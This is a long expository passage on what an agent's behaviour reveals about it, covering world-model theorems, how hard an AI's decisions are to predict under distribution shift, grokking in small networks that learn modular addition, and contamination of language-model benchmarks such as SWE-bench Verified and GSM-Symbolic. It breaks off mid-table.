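In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with some fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The paper defines a *world model* as an estimate of all these probabilities.

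The agent receives its goal as an instruction. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the living room, and then returning to the charger, or an either-or choice between several sequences. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, so the cleaning goal has depth 3. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible. If the best policy achieves a goal 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to achieve it at least 60 percent of the time.

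Richens and colleagues proved that one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the choices of such an agent, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this comes to

√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 ) = √0.01 = 0.1,

so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that handles goals of depth 5,001 would bring the error down to 0.01. An agent with a failure rate of 0.75 would double it to 0.2 at depth 51, which is surprisingly little for an agent that may do so much worse than the best. The bound is less impressive for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 51 can be 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about that event.

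The estimates come from either-or goals that force the agent to bet on an outcome. For example, a room might have a green button, a red button, and a lever that sometimes opens a door. The experimenter gives the agent the goal of either first pressing green and then pulling the lever 25 times with the door opening at most k times, or first pressing red and then pulling the lever 25 times with the door opening more than k times. Pressing the button is one sub-goal, and each of the 25 attempts adds two (pulling the lever and getting the required result), for a depth of 51.

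The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. Suppose the lever works with probability 0.6. The door then opens at most 14 times with probability 0.41, so for k = 14 the agent should press red. It opens at most 15 times with probability 0.58, so for k = 15 the agent should press green. The experimenter raises k step by step, sees the agent switch at 15, and estimates the probability as 15/25 = 0.6. A somewhat worse agent would have to switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button at 14 or 15 would reduce its chance of success to less than three quarters of the best possible.

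The experimenter needs only the agent's first move for each value of k, and no access to its internal workings. The error is often much smaller than the bound. For P = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0 switches at k = 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

### Why one-step goals yield nothing

For n = 1, the formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no other method would work in this case either, because even perfect choices reveal nothing about the probabilities if an agent only ever has to achieve a goal with its next action.

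Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If pulling the lever opens the door 60 percent of the time and pushing it 20 percent, the agent should pull, and the same is true if the figures are 6 percent and 2 percent. The proof uses an even simpler case, in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's behavior is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Longer goals are informative because they let the experimenter compare the unknown probability with a number, the threshold k.

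### From all goals to a sample of them

Because no tester can check every goal up to depth 51, Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still worked on average. With goals up to depth 50, its mean error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model that is known to be there, but it is not evidence that other kinds of agents acquire one.

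*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only low average regret over a specified set of goals. This is much closer to what a tester can measure, because the average can be estimated by drawing goals at random from the set. The version also allows the agent to choose at random. Suppose one button leads to success 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, and the agent presses the worse one with probability w. It succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, which falls short of the best possible by a fraction of two thirds of w. If the shortfall is 10 percent, the agent presses the worse button 15 percent of the time. Low regret thus limits how often the agent can choose the worse option, except where the two options are almost equally likely to succeed and a mistake barely lowers the chance of success.

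Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, kept the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and also allowed random choices, but needed a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose the button, and then does everything right, succeeds half the time whatever k is. That is always at least half the best possible chance, yet its choices reveal nothing about the lever.

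Both also considered agents that see only part of the state. Different hidden mechanisms can then produce the same observations, so we can't always infer the true one from an agent's success. Nayebi showed that to succeed, such an agent must at least remember enough to distinguish past events that make clearly different outcomes likely. It only needs the distinctions that matter for the goals in the test.

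### A world model in a table

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table like Block's, with a stored move for every goal and every course of events, would satisfy the theorem's condition perfectly.

A table of moves for every possible goal would be impossibly large because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. With just two possible sub-goals at each of ten steps, there are 2^10 = 1,024 sequences, and about 10^308 ways to combine them into either-or goals. But the proof uses very few of these goals, and a table for those would be small. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 25 values of k for each, that makes 50,000 first moves. After the first move, the agent only has to keep returning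 to the right state and taking the right action there, so the table needs just 400 more entries, which give the next step from each state toward every other state. The whole table fits in less than ten kilobytes.

This table does as well as any agent could on all the goals the proof uses, and it contains a world model in the sense of the theorem. Anyone can read off a transition probability by finding the value of k at which the listed move changes. Whoever made the table needed to know the probabilities, but the table itself doesn't predict or compare anything when it produces a move, so a script can have a world model in this sense.

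The theorem and the size argument are more informative together. If the goals are random draws from an enormous set, the size argument makes it very unlikely that a system that succeeds is using a list. If the system also does well on either-or goals with many different thresholds, then by the theorem it must contain information about the consequences of its actions. Together, these results suggest that the system has a general procedure for using this information to choose actions. This is close to what most people mean by planning, although neither argument proves that the system considers future events one after another.

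Success at new goals also doesn't guarantee success in a changed environment. Richens and colleagues consider a state made up of two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y. To achieve any goal in the unchanged environment, an agent only needs to know which combinations of X and Y its actions are likely to produce, not whether X affects Y or Y affects X. The direction matters when something outside the agent changes one of the variables.

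### Two models that fit the same record

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about such a change from past behavior. They begin with assumptions that favor the observer. The AI always chooses what it expects to be best, and its internal model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer knows the AI's goal and has complete data from that environment.

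In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Each patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. In the training environment, treatment 1 helps 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 helps 40 percent, so the AI chooses treatment 1.

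Then a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1. The table shows what two possible internal models, A and B, predict:

| Patient type | Z before the drug | Recovery in training (treatment 0 / 1) | Model A with Z fixed at 1 (treatment 0 / 1) | Model B with Z fixed at 1 (treatment 0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
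| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models fit everything that happened in training. With blood pressure fixed at 1, an AI with model A expects recovery rates of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0. The observer can't tell from the AI's past behavior which model it has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

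The two models disagree about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 until the second drug changed it. The patients whose blood pressure was already 1 were all of types 1 and 4. Treatment 1 helped all of them and treatment 0 helped only half, but this doesn't show which treatment is better for types 2, 3 and 5.

The AI in this example is fully goal-directed, and the observer knows its goal. To predict its actions from the goal, the observer also needs to know what the AI expects in the new situation, and the training data do not contain that information.

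This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which shows that an agent that does well under all shifts reveals its causal model through its choices. An agent that has done well in only one environment may have any of several models. Observing the AI in more environments, where someone has fixed some of the variables, narrows down the possible models and can make its choices easier to predict.

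### When an observer can rule out a decision

Sometimes the training data are enough to exclude a choice. Let q be the share of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, and let r₁ and r₀ be their recovery rates under treatments 1 and 0. For these patients, fixing blood pressure at 1 changes nothing, so the old results still apply. Nobody knows what will happen to the others. In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that all of them would recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1. It then expects treatment 1 to be better by

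q·r₁ − (q·r₀ + 1 − q) = q(1 + r₁ − r₀) − 1.

If this number is positive, the AI must prefer treatment 1 whatever model it has, and the observer can rule out treatment 0. In the example, q = 0.4, r₁ = 1 and r₀ = 0.5, so the number is −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. Neither is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the patients already had a blood pressure of 1. The observer can safely predict the AI's choice only if most of the patients were already in the new situation.

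Bellot and colleagues also considered less precise information. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter how much data there are from training. Knowing how common each blood pressure will be helps a little. In another version, 90 percent of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40 percent in training, but nobody knows why. The worst-case figures are then −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0, where −1 is the lowest possible value.

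The observer may also be wrong about the goal. Suppose the AI has its own notion of recovery, and when the official measure indicates that a patient has recovered, the AI's notion agrees at least 90 percent of the time. With blood pressure fixed at 1, the worst-case figures become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the two notions are related, both figures fall to −1.

An AI with a false model can also appear to have the wrong goal. Suppose model A describes the patients correctly, but the AI uses model B. After the second drug, it gives everyone treatment 0, and 20 percent recover, whereas 80 percent would have recovered with treatment 1. An observer might conclude that the AI was never trying to cure anyone, even though it chose the treatment that its model predicted would cure the most patients.

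## A small network that went from memorized sums to a rule

The observer in the medical example could not tell which of two internal models the AI had, because both fit everything it had done. With very small networks, researchers can work out how the numbers inside produce each answer, so they don't have to rely on behavior alone. In the best-studied case, a network first memorized a list of sums and much later learned to add.

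The task is addition modulo a prime number p, which works like addition on a clock with p hours. If the total reaches p, one subtracts p, so for p = 113, 70 + 60 gives 17. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicates that 70 comes after 69. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Experimenters train the network on a random subset and hold out the rest, so they know which entries a memorized table could contain.

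Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on several operations modulo 97. In their most striking example, they trained a network on half of all the division problems. The network solved almost all of these within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of solving the held-out problems until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. They called such delayed success *grokking*.

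The delay depends on the amount of data. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out problems rose more or less together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks never did more than memorize, even with 95 percent of the problems in the training set.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a network adds modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, on 30 percent of the sums. It soon got all of these right, and after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) it also got nearly all of the other 8,900 or so right, compared with about 80 by guessing.

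The network represents numbers as positions on circles. On an ordinary clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, the position of 2. The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles and combines them with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the corresponding one for sines. It then gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer is at an angle of zero and scores 1.

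A single circle is imprecise, because 3 is only 30 degrees from 2 and scores 0.87. The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds, and adds up the scores. Suppose a second circle moves 150 degrees per hour. On it, 9 is at 270 degrees, 5 is at 30 and their sum is at 300, which is again the position of 2. But 3 is now at 90 degrees, far from the sum:

| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score with 30 degrees per hour | Score with 150 degrees per hour | Total |
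|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five circles. Each number sits 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn past the previous one, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5, its two neighbors score about −2.0 each, and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

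To check that the network depended on these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its computation and measured the *loss*, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct answers less probability. When they kept only the five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they removed the corresponding sines and cosines from the network's internal activity, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

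Later work has corrected parts of this account. Other researchers had reported that some networks use a different method, nicknamed the pizza, that adds the two positions as if they were arrows from the center of the circle. On a clock, the arrows to 9 and 5 add up to an arrow that points to 7, halfway between them, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2. The length of the combined arrow depends on how far apart the two numbers are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared 703 networks of several designs and found that the supposed clock and pizza networks represent numbers in nearly the same way. Both add arrows in the first layer, and the pure clock method does not seem to arise naturally.

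In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe a more general method that covers both. Neurons of one frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several frequencies singles out the correct one. In most of the designs they studied, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a much larger table needs only a few more circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) also reports a clock-like method in three language models.

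### The rule forms before the test scores rise

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they measured the rule and the memorized sums separately throughout training. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only those frequencies in the output to measure how well the rule worked alone. For the *excluded loss*, they removed those frequencies and measured performance on the training sums. Memorized sums are spread over all frequencies, so they should still work without those five, but the rule should not.

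Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorized, and the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary losses on training and held-out sums stayed flat while the excluded loss rose. The network still gave the same correct answers to the training sums, but it relied less and less on memory. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorized part shrank and held-out performance suddenly improved. A tester who looked only at the answers at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that the network had just memorized the sums, although most of the rule was already in place.

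These two measures are calculated from the finished network's frequencies, so they can't predict whether a network will succeed. Xu (2026) notes in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalize or may never do so.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a method that doesn't require knowing the frequencies. They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a stretch of training, chosen in advance, in which the training loss varied by less than 8 percent while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90 percent. At intervals, they also fitted a separate output layer to the network's internal activity, using only the training sums. This layer reached 90 percent accuracy on the held-out sums more than 3,000 updates before the network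 itself did. The network's internal activity therefore already contained the information needed for new sums before its own output layer used it well.

A network can contain much of the rule and still fail on sums it hasn't seen. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks on sums modulo 97 in which 30 percent of the answers were wrong. At the end of training they got 0.40 percent of held-out sums right, less than the 1 percent expected from guessing. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with perfect waves that kept the main frequency and timing of the originals, and accuracy rose to 95.8 percent. This shows that training had already produced most of what the rule needs, but not that the original networks were using the rule, since Swaroop supplied the clean shape of the waves.

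Some held-out sums are also less new than they look. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that combines its two inputs by adding them, so 9 + 5 and 5 + 9 are the same input to it. After memorizing its training sums, the network also answered their mirror images in the test set correctly, but it failed completely on sums that were new in either order. The training set contained 75 percent of all sums. With a random split of that size, about 70 percent of the held-out sums have a mirror image in training, so this kind of network could answer most of the test correctly from memorization alone. A tester has to remove those held-out sums before counting successes.

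It is less clear why the change from memory to rule happens when it does. Nanda and colleagues emphasized *weight decay*, a training setting that shrinks all the network's weights a little at every step and so favors solutions with small weights. Their networks generalized only with weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues had used no weight decay in their division example, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without it while the weights grew. The long delay may be unusual. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have produced it outside such artificial tasks mainly by making the starting weights far too large.

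### How much a network can memorize

These networks had enough memory to store every answer, so a shortage of memory did not force them to learn a rule. The network that Power and colleagues trained on division had about 400,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 division problems, and each answer takes about 6.6 bits to store, so the whole table needs about 61,500 bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how many random answers similar small transformers could learn and found a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the network could store about 314,000 bits, or five complete tables. The size argument against Block's machine therefore does not apply here. We can still rule out a table because the network answered problems whose answers it had never received.

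Song and Ye found that some networks with enough capacity to memorize their training problems generalized immediately instead. They explain that the outcome depends on whether a network is faster at memorizing the problems or learning the rule. Larger networks memorize faster, and the delay before generalization begins to appear at roughly the size where memorizing becomes faster than learning the rule.

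Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then leveled off. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

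The figure is not a strict ceiling, because a model might store more with better training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which the amount stored fell with less training, from about 2 bits per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times to 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. There are 900,000 × 900,000 = 8.1 × 10^11 ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and each sum takes about 20 bits, so a table of all the sums would fill about 2,000 gigabytes. The model could hold less than 0.2 percent of that table, even if it stored nothing else. If it correctly adds a few randomly chosen pairs, it is almost certainly not looking up the answers in a table with one entry per pair.

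The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity on data that cannot be compressed, and a table of sums can be. A hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying are enough to reproduce the table, much as schoolchildren multiply large numbers using a memorized times table. The calculation also does not rule out a model that uses a rule that works only when there is nothing to carry and memorizes common exceptions.

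It also gives no protection if the test questions are few and public. The same 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than a billion 20-bit answers, so the answers to a published test of a few thousand questions would easily fit. A correct answer also doesn't show how the model produced it. Morris and colleagues point out that a model may give the value of 2^100 from memory or by calculating it. They therefore count information about a training example as memorized only if the model could not have inferred it from general patterns in the data.

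### A rule without a goal

Nanda and colleagues' finished network gets new sums right, and analysis of its internals shows that it uses a rule. In this case, success in novel situations reliably showed that the network was no longer relying on memorized sums. But the network doesn't want anything. A pocket calculator also adds numbers that nobody has added before, and few people would say that it is trying to get the answers right.

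The goal "give the correct sum" predicts the network's answers very well, but only because it restates the function that the network computes, much as the goal "do whatever this policy does" fits any system. It doesn't specify any outcome that the answers are supposed to bring about.

Like the minimax player, the network scores every option and chooses the one with the highest score. But the minimax player scores a move by what could happen after it, while the network scores an answer only by how well it matches the two numbers. If the experimenters opened a door whenever the network gave a correct sum, and later opened it only for wrong ones, the network would keep adding correctly. It has no input that could reflect the change, and it computes nothing about what follows from its answers. More training could make it give wrong sums, but then the training process would be responding to the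 new consequences.

The rule is a script too, since training fixed it in advance. In the ratio for passing, P(pass | script) is close to zero if the script is a table of the training sums, but close to one if it is a general rule for adding. More held-out sums would therefore never distinguish the network from a system that gave correct sums in order to achieve something. Distinguishing them would require keeping the numbers the same and changing the consequences of the answer, as when the rat's lever stayed the same but its food had become disgusting.

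## Language models on altered, fresh and unsolved problems

The experimenters who trained a network to add modulo 113 knew which sums they had held out, but nobody knows exactly which problems a large language model has not seen. These models learn to predict text from much of the internet, books and computer code. Most developers do not publish this training data, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. When such a model solves a problem, the solution may have been in the data. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a system's training data.

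Besides exact copies, training data may contain a test question as a paraphrase on a forum, a translation, or a textbook exercise that needs the same trick. Developers also have language models write practice problems, known as synthetic data. If a model imitates a well-known test when writing these problems, they may closely resemble the real ones even if nobody copied them.

### Searching for known problems in training data

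The developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues were therefore able to search that data for test problems. They mainly looked for *semantic duplicates*, training items that are worded differently from a test item but can teach a model all it needs to solve it. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a test of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a different function that does the same job, with other variable names and another method.

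The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text, including 1 percent of the data from Olmo 3's first stage of training and all the data from later stages. For each test problem, a program picked out the passages closest in meaning, and a second language model judged whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. At least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was in the training data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

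Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much duplicates help. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of 125 problems, half of a reasoning test called MuSR. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those problems and by about as much on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training data. Training on texts that merely resembled the test problems made hardly any difference. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, roughly their natural rate, scores on the MuSR problems without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points.

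Accuracy on a related test by other makers did not improve, though the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test. Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains *shallow generalization*, since they extend to new items from the same test but not to related tests. The untouched problems were new as far as this training was concerned, so a stored answer cannot explain the gain. The model had apparently learned something that works for MuSR problems in general, such as a typical line of argument. Even when an item is new, then, a model may be following a script that fits the whole test.

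### Three ways to detect contamination

The usual method is to look for *text overlap*. Developers remove training documents that share a long enough run of text with a test item. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4 it looked for runs of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several such filters to the semantic duplicates they had found:

| Filter | Share of CodeForces duplicates removed | Share of MBPP duplicates removed |
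|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A filter that compares strings will also miss most translations, and outsiders cannot apply one to data they don't have.

Another method of detecting contamination compares the *likelihood* of a question's original wording with that of a reworded version. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a text gives the probability of the whole text. A model that has often trained on a question should assign a higher probability to the original wording. Suppose the question has 40 words, and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 in the original and 0.4 in the reworded version. The original is then (0.5/0.4)^40,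 or about 7,500, times as probable. Even a ratio this large could arise because the original is more conventional English, so the tester needs to compare it with the ratios for similar questions that the model cannot have seen. Many companies do not reveal the probabilities, and the method may miss contamination if the model learned from a paraphrase.

The third method needs only the model's answers. The tester compares the model's scores on problems published before and after its *training cutoff*, the date of its most recent training data. If the model relied on remembered solutions, its score should drop at that date. However, the later problems may also be harder. A second model with a later cutoff can help separate these explanations. Suppose a model with a January cutoff solves 70 percent of the problems from before January and 50 percent of those from the following spring, while a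 model with a summer cutoff solves 75 and 67 percent. The second model could have seen both sets, so its 8-point drop suggests that the spring problems are harder. The other 12 points of the first model's 20-point drop would then be due to contamination, provided that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by about the same amount.

This comparison can also miss a model's reliance on familiar problems. Developers may keep training a model on material newer than its stated cutoff, and a newly published problem may be an old one reworded. If the model has practiced on synthetic problems in the style of the test, it will do better on problems from both before and after the cutoff, and no drop will appear.

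### A coding test that rewarded memory

A tester can also try to get the model to recite the test. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had released in August 2024. Most leading developers used the set to compare their models. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before a person fixed it, and has to write its own fix that passes tests it cannot see.

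The projects are public, and many developers train models on them. In a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination as high. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, when the group runs the benchmark itself, it blocks network access and deletes each project's later history, because models could otherwise look up the human repair. These measures can't stop a model from recalling a repair it saw in training.

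OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced a fix from a fragment of the task description. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand.

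This is strong evidence that all three models had trained on at least some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence that memorization raised their scores, because a model that can recite a repair might also have been able to work it out. Even if the models had recited nothing, memorization could still have raised their scores, since a model may retain enough to help it with a task but too little to quote.

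OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that the tests often rejected correct repairs. It had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails.

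Success can be a sign of memory when passing a task requires a detail that nobody could work out from the description. A skilled model that has never been exposed to the original repair is very unlikely to pass, while a model that remembers it may well pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter had been added in about version 4.1.

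The 59.4 percent is 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. If these tasks were impossible without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, a model that had never seen the benchmark could score at most about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room for better programming to raise it. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

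OpenAI recommended the SWE-bench Pro benchmark instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model recited a complete fix. In July, however, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were also broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) recommends publishing every ranking with the results of audits and leak checks, and with a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks.

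### Altered rules

A tester who cannot find out what a model has seen can change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. The reversed rule in tic-tac-toe did this. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied the idea to language models in 11 tasks, each with a familiar version and one in which a usual assumption no longer held.

Addition in base 9 illustrates the approach. There is no digit 9, so one carries at nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 27, one adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, writes down 3 and carries 1, which gives 73. A model that adds in base 10 as usual will answer 72. The answer therefore shows which procedure the model followed.

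*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 did substantially worse on the altered versions, with or without instructions to reason step by step, but in most cases still did better than chance. This result doesn't fit a model that only repeated familiar answers, which should have failed the altered versions completely, or one with a fully general method, which should have done about equally well on the original and altered versions.

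A model might also fail because it has not understood the new rule, so the experimenters added a *comprehension check*, an easier question about the altered condition. For base 9, the question could be which number follows 8 (the answer is 10). GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the altered tasks, so misunderstanding does not explain its errors.

That control does not make the two versions equally hard, though. People who understand base 9 also make more mistakes in it than in base 10, because they have had less practice. A model that scores lower may therefore have a general method but use it unreliably in unfamiliar conditions. Success is easier to interpret, because the familiar answer would have been wrong and the model cannot have passed by repeating it. However, the internet also contains some base-9 arithmetic, which the model may have seen.

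### New names and numbers

The other well-known study of altered problems made a much smaller change. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make GSM-Symbolic, a test of 5,000 questions. A model that could reason should do as well on the variants as on the originals, but the 25 models they tested were consistently less accurate on the variants. The researchers suggested that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

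In one question of this type, Nina picks 14 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, then gives 9 away, and the model must work out how many she has left. The answer is 14 + 28 − 9 = 33. In a variant, Omar picks 37 pears on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, then gives 58 away, which leaves 53. A model that had stored "33" would get the variant wrong, but a model that had stored the recipe "triple the first number and subtract the second" would get all 50 variants right. Success on them therefore rules out only recall of the particular answer.

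Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions. *Reason from Future* (2025) describes two of them, which add one or two conditions to each question, and reports that the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct lost accuracy on both as well as on the basic variants. Added conditions would lower the score even of a model that used a general method instead of memorization. If such a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it will answer the three-step question about Nina correctly 86 percent of the time. Adding that a third of her remaining apples are rotten and she throws those away makes it a five-step problem, and the figure falls to 77 percent.

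In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that changing names and numbers did not avoid this difficulty, although it was meant to. The numbers in the variants were generally larger than those in the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had written. The gap between the two distributions is 12 percentage points at its widest.

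Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the original models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that caused technical trouble. They first tested whether the drops were larger than chance would produce. On a set of only 100 questions, a model that solves each one with probability 0.8 will by chance score below 76 or above 84 about one time in four. The 5,000 variants are also less informative than 5,000 separate questions, because all 50 variants of a hard question tend to be hard. When the researchers allowed for this by treating each original and its variants as a group, the scores of only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly.

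The other 12 may still have lost some accuracy, since a test based on 100 originals can easily miss a small effect. Chance alone would produce an average of one significant result among 20 models, and there were 8, so the effect was probably real for some of the models.

To measure the influence of larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues added up the logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question:

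γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question that contains 12, 5 and 300 has a γ of 1.08 + 0.70 + 2.48 = 4.26. Replacing 12 with 120 would raise γ by 1. After adjustment for the estimated effect of γ on each model's accuracy, the difference in accuracy between originals and variants was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models.

They also changed the worked examples that the models received before each question. In some versions, the examples first listed the given quantities. In others, the model wrote a short program and Python did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop with any of the four new formats. The pattern of results suggested different weaknesses in different models:

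| Model | What happened | Likely cause |
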